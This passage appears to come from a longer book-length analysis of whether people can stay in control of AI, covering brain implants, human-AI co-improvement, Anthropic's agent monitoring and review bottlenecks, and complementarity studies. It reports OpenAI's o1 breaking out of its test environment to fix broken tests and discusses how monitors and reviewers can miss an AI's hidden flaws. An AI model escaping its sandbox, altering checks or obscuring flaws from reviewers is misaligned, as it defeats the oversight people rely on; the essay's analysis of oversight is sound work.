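Suppose a task takes a person 100 hours, 10 of them spent thinking and 90 on work that an AI can take over. If the AI is a hundred times faster than the person, the 90 hours become 0.9 and the task takes 10.9 hours. An interface that also halves the thinking time brings the total to 5.9 hours. An AI that does everything itself at the same speed finishes in 1 hour. The table shows the same calculation for an AI a thousand times faster than a person.

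| Who does the task | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Person and AI | 10.9 hours | 10.09 hours |
| Person and AI, with the interface | 5.9 hours | 5.09 hours |
| AI alone | 1 hour | 0.1 hours |

The person with the interface takes about six times as long when working with the slower AI as that AI takes alone. With the faster AI, she takes about 51 times as long, even though her interface is just as good. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less once another part takes up most of the time.

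It is also optimistic to assume that the interface would halve her thinking time. If 2 of the 10 hours go on typing and reading, an interface that made both instantaneous would still leave 8 hours of thought, for a total of 8.9 hours. To match even the slower AI, she would have to do her 10 hours of thinking in 6 minutes.

The example assumes that the AI can do her thinking as well as she does. As long as it can't, the partnership may still produce a better result than the AI alone, even though it is slower. But then she stays in the process because of her judgement, which she could contribute through a keyboard.

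### Making only the decisions that matter

A chief executive controls a company without working at the speed of all its staff. *Humanity's Next Leap* predicts that every person will run a vast organisation of AI workers in the same way. On this view, people don't have to keep up with AI, because they only need to make the few decisions that matter.

The arithmetic supports this reply. Choosing one of a thousand equally likely plans takes about 10 bits, or one second at Zheng and Meister's rate. Jiang observes that small choices can control complex behaviour, as when someone solving a Rubik's cube decides to turn one face and makes the finger movements from practice. In the 100-hour task, a person who spent half an hour on the most important choices and left everything else to the slower AI would finish in about 1.5 hours without surgery, compared with 5.9 hours using the interface.

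If the reply succeeds, though, the implant is unnecessary, because a telephone could carry the decisions. The person also still needs to understand what she is choosing, which the operators at Three Mile Island did not. *Humanity's Next Leap* accepts that people's AI systems may interact in ways those people don't understand in detail. Someone choosing among a thousand plans also relies on the AI to have listed a good one and to have told her that the decision was worth her half hour, and a faster connection to the AI doesn't improve the list.

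### Neuralink and its rivals in 2026

Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles* reports that Neuralink had implanted 12 people by September 2025 and had 21 trial participants by the end of January 2026. In July 2024 Musk had predicted that about a thousand people would have the implant by 2026. In November 2026 the company gave the number as "30+" when it announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had allowed it to begin LINK, a late-stage trial whose results could support an application to sell the device. Hollie Silverman stresses in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to run the trial does not mean the implant is approved.

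The implant's threads record activity in the part of the brain that controls movement, and software turns it into commands that let participants move cursors, type and operate robotic arms. 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) describes a company video from July in which one participant drives a powered wheelchair. Tom's Hardware's *Neuralink trial participant ditches mouth stick to play GTA 6* reports that another plays *GTA 6* and presses a button on the controller by imagining a tap of his ring finger.

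In *The Merge*, a magazine profile, Vance describes Noland Arbaugh as having AI "fused right into his brain". *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a more sober 2026 review, describes brain implants like his as inferring commands like "move the cursor", and notes that most public information about Neuralink comes from trial registrations and the company's own posts.

One participant in a trial for people with severe speech impairments has tried a Neuralink prototype that is the closest thing so far to a merge with a modern AI system. He uses his brain implant to give instructions to the AI agent Grok, which then carries out tasks on a computer. According to Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026), Neuralink has published no detailed figures on the prototype's speed or accuracy. The implant does the job of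 a keyboard, and Grok remains a separate system.

Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) collects the figures Neuralink has published for cursor control. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits a second with a mouse. Several Neuralink participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 in his first week. Participants have also typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that a participant in a separate research project typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of the words wrong.

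A Stanford study in 2017 recorded 3.7 bits a second from its best volunteer, so the top rate has roughly tripled in nine years. The comparison is rough because results depend on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, measured only about 5 to 6 bits a second for a mouse, and under 0.5 for Brainfingers, a device that needs no surgery. Even on Neuralink's own figures, a healthy person would gain almost nothing from the present implant.

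The companies' plans go much further. On December 31, 2025, Musk promised high-volume production and almost fully automated surgery during 2026, Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Elon Musk*. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* says that Neuralink plans to start putting implants in healthy people by 2030.

Altman has co-founded a competitor, Merge Labs, which hopes to use ultrasound instead of electrodes. It raised $252 million from investors including OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. UNIAN reports that a product may take years or decades, and that Altman has said he wouldn't have anything implanted in his head. Bridge Neurotech, which also plans to read the brain with ultrasound, without surgery, raised $13.5 million in October 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘The pieces are finally in place’*.

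Whether any of this can arrive in time depends on when AI surpasses humans. The philosopher Émile Torres notes in The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (2026) that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within five years. The number of people with Neuralink implants rose from 12 to about 30 in 14 months. If it kept multiplying at that rate, it would reach a million in around 2040. This projection is crude because companies keep early trials small on purpose and sales could grow much faster after approval. But a quicker rollout of the present device would only let more people control a computer about as fast as they could with a mouse. The fourth premise holds only if AI progresses more slowly than these executives expect, or if someone builds a much better device than any demonstrated so far.

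### What a link adds to the risk

A keyboard transmits only the keys someone presses. A powerful implant, Jiang writes, could also pick up a word the user considered and rejected, an action they prepared and then cancelled, or an emotion they hadn't reported. Something has to determine which of these are transmitted. Participants in Neuralink's speech trial used to press a physical button to start and stop the decoding. Chip.pl reports that the company has now tested software that detects from brain activity when the user wants to speak. This is a great help to someone losing the last of their muscle control, but it also means that the software infers whether they meant to share a thought.

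Recorded brain data would be valuable to others too. *Humanity's Next Leap* generally opposes early regulation, but it calls for stronger legal protection of such data and raises the question of how subpoenas and search warrants would work once the data exists.

Other devices send signals to the brain. Doctors already treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease with implants that detect abnormal activity and respond with electrical pulses. Neuralink's planned device for blind people, Blindsight, would send camera images straight to the brain's visual area. Clubic reports that the company has published results only from monkeys and has never put the device in a person. None of these devices inserts beliefs or desires, but someone who saw only through Blindsight would see what its software showed them. If the supplier altered the picture, they could not check it with their own eyes.

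Implants also tie people to a supplier. Weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads pulled back from his brain, and he regained control of the cursor only after Neuralink's engineers changed their algorithms. *Neuralink's grand vision isn't scientifically supported*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, describes hundreds of blind people with useless or failing eye implants that nobody can repair because the manufacturers went out of business. A dissatisfied chatbot user can switch to another chatbot in minutes, whereas replacing an implant takes surgery. In Mohseni's terms, the implant user is worse off if cooperation breaks down, so the supplier can demand more.

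Some people may be unable to get a link at all. A 2026 article in the journal *Science China Information Sciences* warns of "biological-technological stratification". According to Rambler's summary, *Эволюция человека не успевает за развитием ИИ, считают ученые*, the article argues that if only wealthy people can afford advanced cognitive support, inequality will extend beyond income to mental and physical abilities. The article proposes oversight in stages. Developers would first disclose their computing power and the origin of their training data. Once AI forms a working loop with a person's body or nerves, users would have the right to disconnect at any time. Later, international bodies modelled on CERN and the International Atomic Energy Agency would help reduce the world's dependence on a few companies. The right to disconnect would protect people less if their jobs required the link,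 because disconnecting would mean giving up their income.

Torres predicts that the technology's owners will never let most people merge, and cites billionaires' gated communities and private bunkers. These are weak evidence of a plan to exclude anyone from brain interfaces, but stratification could arise without one. If a link let people keep up with AI, its first few thousand users would gain a large advantage, which they might use to shape the rules before the price came down. This is a problem for the merger argument even if the technology works, because helping some people keep up with AI would widen the gap between them and everyone else.

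### Whether merged people would still be humanity

Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that the "full-on-crazy version" of the merge is uploading brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres replies that uploaded people would have no bodies, would never age and could share memories directly, and so would be a new species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* concludes that Altman's good outcome would itself be human extinction. Torres objects to replacing human beings with something else, not to every union with technology. People have extended their bodies since the first stone tools, and Torres accepts pacemakers and cochlear implants as improvements to human life. But a long series of small changes might lead from such improvements to replacement, with no obvious stopping point.

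However, species is a poor guide to who holds power. A judge might have an implant that drafts her rulings and makes her feel that she agrees with each one. She would still be human, but her own reasons and values would no longer affect the verdicts. Another judge might be uploaded to a computer, yet remember her life, care about the same people and still weigh each case for herself. Torres would say the upload isn't human, and philosophers disagree about whether she is even the same person as the woman whose brain the computer copied. But that woman's values would still influence the verdicts.

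In the 100-hour task, a merged person would have to compress 10 hours of human thought into 6 minutes to finish as fast as the AI alone. She could do this by uploading her mind to faster hardware or by handing nearly all of the thinking to the machine part of herself. If she kept an ordinary brain, only the second option would be open to her, however good its connection to the machine. So the merged people who kept up would be the ones whose claim to be human, or to be deciding for themselves, was most doubtful.

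Someone who cares mainly that human values survive might accept uploading on these terms. But uploading would do little for people who were not uploaded, as in Hanson's scenario of an economy run by uploads.

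## The argument that people who take part in every step can steer

Brain implants are meant to make people fast enough to keep up with AI. Another proposal would instead change how companies develop AI. Researchers would steer the technology by working with AI systems on every stage of building the next ones.

### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster (2025), of Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR, call this arrangement co-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They contrast it with self-improving AI, which people build but which then improves itself without them. Partial self-improvement is already routine. In ordinary training, a program adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, while people choose the data and the objective. Some newer models also write their own practice problems and grade their own answers. Weston and Foerster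 describe complete self-improvement, in which a system would design a series of increasingly capable successors, as still theoretical.

Under co-improvement, a person and an AI share the whole research cycle. They choose a problem, build a test for it, think of methods, design and run experiments, and analyse the errors. They also work together on safety methods and on the values that models should have. Suppose a model cites books that don't exist. A self-improving system might generate practice questions and retrain itself until it scored better on a test of references. A researcher working with the system could notice that the test rewards confident guesses, and decide she wants a model that answers "I don't know" when it has no reference, even if its score drops. Weston and Foerster accept that some of this collaboration already comes as a by-product of better models, but they want developers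 to train for it directly, as developers have done with coding.

They claim that co-improvement is a faster and safer route to superintelligence than self-improvement. Past breakthroughs took human researchers years of small results and dead ends, and AI is not yet mature enough to find the next one alone, so they expect people and AI to reach superintelligence sooner by working together. They think this is safer because people can redirect the work at each step, whereas an autonomous system might pursue a goal that leaves out human needs. Their position paper reports no experiment comparing a shared project with an autonomous one.

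### From taking part to steering

Weston and Foerster give reasons to think that people and AI now have different strengths, and that doing research together gives people chances to correct its course. They say much less about whether people will use those chances well and whether developers will keep offering them, both of which are necessary for people to stay in control.

Several chances to catch a mistake are much better than one if they are independent. Suppose an AI proposes a training method with a hidden flaw, and a researcher has a 20 per cent chance of spotting it at each of the six stages of the research cycle. Her chance of spotting it at least once is $1 - 0.8^6$, or about 74 per cent. But if she relies throughout on the AI's own description of the method, and the description obscures the flaw at one stage, it probably does so at all six. Her overall chance could then be little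 better than 20 per cent, even though she took part in every step.

The assumption about different strengths is also temporary, by Weston and Foerster's own account. They expect AI eventually to surpass people on all measures by a large margin, and successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. Yet they envision humans as "always a necessary, but maximally augmented" part of every kind of decision-making. They describe no mechanism that would keep people necessary once AI did every task better. A company or a government could still require a person's approval, but the person would then be involved because of the rule, and someone would have to defend the rule against everyone who found it slow.

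They are optimistic that greater capability will itself reduce harm. Their example is jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a model into breaking its rules. They attribute this to the model not understanding that someone is tricking it. They may be right about jailbreaking. But a less capable model could not have broken out of its test environment to fix some broken tests, as OpenAI's o1 did according to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to a book on the dangers of superintelligence.

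### Early influence on later systems

Weston and Foerster's best reply is that people don't have to take part forever if they take part early enough. The two want this research to start now, before companies have fully deployed the systems and it is too late. While people still understand the work, they can decide what counts as success, which values training should reward and which tests a new model must pass. Those decisions could shape every later system, much as the framers of a constitution can influence a country long after they die.

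The strength of this reply depends on how faithfully each system passes those decisions on. Suppose that after people stop contributing, each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of handing a value on intact to the next. The probability that the value survives ten generations is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per generation, it is about 90 per cent. Ten generations would take little more than a year if each model designed its successor at the pace at which the AI company Anthropic trained models in 2026. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October of that year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

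Even if the inheritance were perfect, people would be governed by what one group of researchers thought best in the 2020s. If nobody could revise those choices, humanity might live well and still meet Sienicki and Sienicki's condition for permanent disempowerment. The reply is therefore a stronger argument that early participation makes AI more benevolent than that it keeps people in control. The researchers could use their early influence to give later generations a way to change course, but they would have to choose to do so.

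### Why useful tools tend to become agents

Developers may also remove people well before AI surpasses them at everything. In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out the best action and explains it to the user, while an agent works out the best action and carries it out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route that the driver can take or ignore.

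The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that this arrangement won't last, for two reasons. The first is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a share-trading system's decisions, better software can at most double the system's speed, while a rival without the overseer has no such limit. Removing the person can therefore be profitable even if the replacement is worse in some respects. The second reason is that people mostly want results rather than advice, as a driver wants to reach her destination and would happily skip the driving.

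Gwern's other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next or how long to think about a question learns more from the same resources than one that takes what it is given. Gwern also offers a short proof that, with enough data, an agent should do at least as well as a tool, because it can always decline to act, and better wherever action helps. But the proof covers only the score the system is trying to maximise. If its owners also want to be able to understand and interrupt it, and the score leaves that out, the agent can score higher and still be worse to own. One could also object that modern models get much of their ability from predicting fixed text, which involves no action in the world. Developers then add the ability to act anyway, because users want it and it makes business sense, as *Aren't AIs just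 tools?* points out.

An AI tool may even recommend a larger role for itself. *Tools want to become agents* considers a request for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources. The AI is one of those resources and may be better at the job than any of the others, so the best plan would use it. On the electricity grid, for example, the cheapest honest plan for running the control room might be to let the AI run it. The engineers would then approve their own removal for good reasons, without being deceived.

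Karnofsky's own example shows that people can take part in every step and still have little influence. Drivers who follow Google Maps make every turn themselves, but Gwern points out that when enormous numbers of them act on its suggestions, the suggestions change traffic across a city, sometimes for the worse. No driver controls that overall effect, even though each could refuse a turn.

Gwern concedes that laws, fear of rare disasters and worries about many systems failing at once could slow or stop the move to agents, though he expects the pressure to persist. His argument applies only partly to Weston and Foerster, because the systems they want are already agents, which run experiments and propose ideas. The open question is whether these agents will keep consulting people, and Weston and Foerster's training plan may make this less likely. *Cyborgism*, which proposed that only the human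 should steer, warned that developers could use records of human steering to automate it. To teach a model to collaborate, developers need examples of good collaboration, such as a researcher rejecting three proposed experiments and picking the fourth. A model trained on thousands of such choices can become a better partner for the researcher and also learn to choose as she does.

### Who does the research at Anthropic

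Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September 2026. It covers how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it allocates computing power. All the figures are self-reported.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to rate its work on a scale from the research group Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per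 cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none had reached AL5.

Under these definitions, people still set the goals, because someone writes the high-level prompt. At AL4, Claude does most of the work and a person is supposed to check it. AL3, the level closest to co-improvement, still accounted for about two thirds of the work, but in six months roughly a quarter of the total moved into AL4, where people supervise a task instead of sharing it. The index compares only two dates, and supervisors who pay attention can still redirect a project. Even so, the shift suggests that a company can pass through something like co-improvement quickly, without anyone deciding to abandon it.

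Other results from Anthropic help show which steps people still do better than AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is execution, where one would expect AI to catch up early. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic also compared models with people on a task closer to steering, choosing the next step in a research session. The best model's choice beat the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

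Anthropic's staff still saw research taste, the sense of which problems matter and when an approach is a dead end, as the human advantage. That is compatible with the 64 per cent finding, because choosing the next step within a session is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme. The 64 per cent figure also doesn't measure whose purposes the better step served. Still, the finding weakens the idea that people will supply the direction while AI supplies the labour, because direction consists partly of choices like these, and a researcher who knows the model usually chooses better has a reason to let it choose.

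OpenAI has the same goal. The Indian Express reports that the company claims strong progress towards a model that could carry out AI research by March 2028.

### The limit set by human review time

People who can't do the work faster can try to check it, but checking takes time too. Suppose a team has 60 hours a week for reviewing code, and a careful review of one change takes half an hour. The team can review 120 changes a week. If AI raises the number of changes from 120 to 480, the team can review a quarter of them carefully, give each one seven and a half minutes, or hold three quarters of them back. In general, with $C$ hours for review, $N$ changes and $t$ hours per careful review, the share that people can properly check is at most

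$$f = \frac{C}{Nt}.$$

Doubling the output halves this share unless the company hires more reviewers or makes the changes easier to read.

Anthropic says it has reached this limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint on how fast the company can use the code Claude produces. This is mildly reassuring, since it means Anthropic still requires review. But it also means that every hour of review now visibly delays the use of new code. Anthropic has argued that one laboratory pausing development alone would only change which company leads. A laboratory that insisted on careful review while its rivals dropped it would face the same problem.

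Anthropic expects the ratio to become much more extreme. According to The Decoder, the company thinks it is heading for a future in which people keep "directional control" and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In a 40-hour week, each person would then have 24 minutes to direct and check what one full-time worker used to produce in a week, or about two and a half minutes at the higher figure. That might be enough time to set a goal, but it would not be enough to find a subtle flaw in how the AI pursued it.

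Another way around the limit is to have software check first and pass the doubtful cases to people. Anthropic already monitors its agents this way. Mint reports that in August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out, and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system looked for problems afterwards and flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of these reached a person.

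So people saw about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts, and an even smaller share of everything the agents did. That may be a sensible use of their time if the software ranks the cases well. But the 50 won't include a problem that the software doesn't recognise, so studying them more closely won't reveal it. People in this arrangement check the monitor's judgement as much as the agents' behaviour, and they need an independent way to do that, such as reading a random sample of the transcripts it cleared.

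### Faster progress and less time to steer

Weston and Foerster's claim about speed now has some outside support. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. Staff told METR that this part came mainly from AI assisting people, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

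The Indian Express reports that employees who used the most capable internal model told METR it made them about 12 times as productive on average. They may be overestimating, but a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If AI made about 55 per cent of the original research work 12 times faster and left the rest as it was, total speed would double. The remaining 45 per cent would then take up about nine tenths of the time. Some of that time would be spent waiting for experiments, and some would be spent by people thinking and reviewing, which a company in a hurry would try to cut next.

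METR's findings support the claim that people with AI make faster progress than they did with weaker AI. They don't compare people using AI with AI working alone, because no AI yet does the whole job. Faster progress is also in tension with the claim about safety, because Weston and Foerster take comfort from the time that remains before AI outdoes people at research, and faster progress shortens that time. Co-improvement may well be safer than autonomous self-improvement, their baseline, but it could be more dangerous than the slower development that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026. It could still be safer than slower development if it sped up safety research more than everything else. Mint reports that in one week in July, safety work received about 12 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI-driven research, compared with about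 6 per cent of the computing power it used for all AI research.

The people in the loop are mostly employees of a few companies, and outsiders can correct the course of AI development only if they know what it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration of AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

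Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, but defended it by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Weston and Foerster want researchers to publish openly so that others can verify and build on their results. McCandlish's objection to publishing research that speeds up AI is that rivals could build on it too.

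## Whether people improve what AI can do alone, and for how long

Companies have less reason to take people out of AI research, or any other work, as long as people improve the results. To test whether they do, a study has to compare the human-AI team with both the AI alone and the person alone, but many studies compare it only with the person alone.

### Beating the AI as well as the person

Complementarity is the case in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines it by comparing errors on the same set of tasks. If $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_T$ are the average errors of the human, the AI and the team, there is complementarity when

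$$L_T < \min(L_H, L_{AI}).$$

People working with AI can do better than people working alone and still do worse than the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, mostly qualified doctors. Participants without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 57.5 per cent for those who saw suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-5. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1 per cent. A hospital that looked only at the first two figures would conclude that the partnership works, but the third would give it reason to question what the doctors were adding.

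A firm that competes on results therefore has a performance reason to keep the person only if there is complementarity, meaning that the team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. If the team beats the person but not the AI, the firm has reason to use the AI alone. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, point out that a firm already running a team doesn't observe how either would perform alone, and has to pay to repeat tasks with the human alone or the AI alone to find out. They also let the firm demand a minimum gain over each alternative, which matters because the person has to be paid.

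Complementarity has to come from some difference between the partners. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) lists possible differences in information, objectives, models of the world and abilities to act. For example, a doctor who pressed a patient's side and saw him wince has information that an AI reading the notes may lack.

### What experiments showed up to 2023

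*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-AI teams scored 0.64 higher than people working alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. These differences are in Hedges' $g$, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

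Teams did worse than the better partner by 0.27 when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when it was to create something, such as a text or an image. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but there were only 34 results for creation, too few to rule out that the true gain there is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines an idea, which a person may supply, with routine filling in, which an AI does well.

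Which partner was stronger mattered even more. Adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone when people outperformed the AI, but when the AI outperformed people, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. In classifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69, below the AI's 73. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the AI.

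If that pattern is general, progress in AI will keep moving tasks from the group where teams gain to the group where they lose. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the experiments predate the leading language models and mostly involve systems that sort things into categories. In over 95 per cent of the systems, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

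### Medicine with recent models

Medical studies with newer models mostly show the same pattern. In the kidney trial, the doctors with AI answered each case first and then saw GPT-5's suggestion. GPT-5 was right 178 times when the doctor's first answer was wrong, but the doctors corrected only 85 of those answers. Bad advice did little damage, since only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. The doctors with AI therefore did worse than GPT-5 alone mainly because they rejected good advice.

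*RareLens* (2026) reports a wider gap for rare diseases. The AI successfully handled 21.3 per cent of cases from end to end, compared with 10.0 per cent for physicians using it and 0.8 per cent for unaided physicians. Khosravi and Huo reanalysed two studies of chest X-rays and skin cancer, which covered six settings and 8,723 judgements. In all six settings, clinicians did better with AI than without it, but worse than the AI alone.

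The most encouraging medical result comes from a trial that changed how doctors and AI worked together. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its own diagnosis with theirs and commented on where they disagreed. The physicians averaged 75 per cent with their usual resources, 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, and 82 per cent when it gave its opinion second. The AI alone scored 90 per cent according to the paper's abstract and 87 per cent according to its results section, and neither kind of team differed significantly from it. The better design closed most of the gap between the physicians and the AI, but the teams did not outperform the AI alone.

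All these studies probably overstate the AI's ability. Bentegeac and colleagues point out that a written case contains tidy information about a single diagnosis, whereas real patients' records are scattered and noisy. They cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, in which the models beat human clinicians in only 33 per cent of direct comparisons, and less often when the task was realistic or the clinician experienced. Doctors also contribute by finding the facts that go into a written case, which a trial that starts from the written case can't measure.

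### Where teams have won

In other fields, teams of people and AI have done better than either did alone. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) tested people and a language model on deciding how much stock to order, with an ordinary planning algorithm advising both. People who also saw the language model's advice before deciding scored 0.534 on average, about 10 per cent higher than the 0.484 for the better of the person and the model working separately.

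*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in programming. AI alone solved 0.67 per cent of the tasks, programmers alone 18.89 per cent, and programmers with AI 31.11 per cent. But Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to need both partners, with vague requirements or poorly documented old code to defeat the AI, and tedious stretches to slow down the 45 programmers. They kept a type of task only if a standard model solved at most 5 per cent of the examples and each of several leading models at most 10 per cent. The result shows that such tasks exist, but not how common they are or how many of them the next generation of models will solve alone.

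Evidence on whether people improve AI forecasts is mixed. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a tournament on predicting how new ventures would fare, adding the best human expert's predictions to the best model's brought no improvement. The tournament only combined finished predictions, so people and AI might do better by discussing them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, on a test the paper calls relatively easy. Combining the system's forecasts with prediction-market prices gave better results than either alone. This complementarity is unusual because the traders need not know that the AI exists. A firm could use their knowledge by reading the price, without giving any of them a say in its decisions.

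### When a reviewer makes results worse

The commonest way to keep a person involved is to have her check the AI's answers. Imagine a reviewer who catches and corrects 40 per cent of an AI's errors but wrongly overturns 3 per cent of its correct answers. If the AI's accuracy is $p$, her catch rate $c$ and her rate of wrongly overturning $w$, the accuracy of the two together is

$$p(1-w) + (1-p)c.$$

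She improves on the AI when the errors she removes outnumber those she adds, which means $(1-p)c > pw$, or

$$p < \frac{c}{c+w} = \frac{0.40}{0.40+0.03} \approx 0.93.$$

The table applies this to 1,000 cases and assumes that her time costs $2 a case.

| AI's accuracy alone | Errors she corrects | Correct answers she spoils | Accuracy with her | Cost of each error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80 | 24 | 85.6% | $36 |
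| 90% | 40 | 27 | 91.3% | $154 |
| 92% | 32 | 27.6 | 92.44% | $455 |
| 95% | 20 | 28.5 | 94.15% | none removed |

She is equally good at her job in every row, but as the AI improves, she has fewer errors to find and more correct answers to spoil. To be of use when the AI is 95 per cent accurate, she would have to spoil fewer than 2.1 per cent of its correct answers. At 99 per cent, she would have to spoil fewer than about 0.4 per cent.

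Competition would remove the reviewer before the break-even point. When the AI is 92 per cent accurate, she still improves the results, but a rival without a reviewer would make only 4.4 more errors in 1,000 cases and save $2,000. The rival can win by cutting its price unless an error costs customers more than $455 and they can tell which firm makes fewer errors. If the AI began at 80 per cent accuracy and its error rate halved every year, the reviewer would stop improving accuracy after about eighteen months. This may happen sooner, because the remaining errors are likely to be harder to spot and her skill may decline. But a better AI is also given harder tasks, where its accuracy starts low again and a reviewer can help.

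In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) provide real figures for such a comparison. They chose tasks that are difficult for AI, such as judging whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or a model was being deceptive. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions and took the most common answer from groups of three. People were right 62.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3 per cent. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7 per cent of the time, close to the imaginary reviewer's 40. But they were also wrong on about 24 per cent of the questions Sonnet got right. If their answers had always replaced Sonnet's, the break-even accuracy would have been about 61 per cent, and Sonnet was already above that. A real reviewer would do less damage if she overruled the AI only when she felt sure.

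Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0 per cent, but Shi and colleagues found no reliable way to tell. They tried 260 combinations of tasks and confidence measures, and even the best rule for each scored on average 0.3 percentage points below the better of the people and the AI. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with the smaller model GPT-5-mini, which scored 68.9 per cent alone and 69.3 per cent combined with people. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of the questions, and the AI was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. This is also a problem for the Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar's proposal, described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, that AI read the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. The proposal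 only works if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

Showing reviewers an AI's reasoning can make them worse at correcting its mistakes. When Shi and colleagues showed people three possible answers from Sonnet with a reason for each, people did better on the questions Sonnet got right. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, which are the ones a reviewer is needed for, their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison wasn't randomised, so other differences may have contributed, but the drop is large.

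In the same work, people's errors were less correlated with an AI's errors (0.41) than two leading models' errors were with each other (0.60). A company that replaced its human reviewers with a second model might therefore lose some of the variety that makes checking worthwhile.

### Chess and the cyborg period

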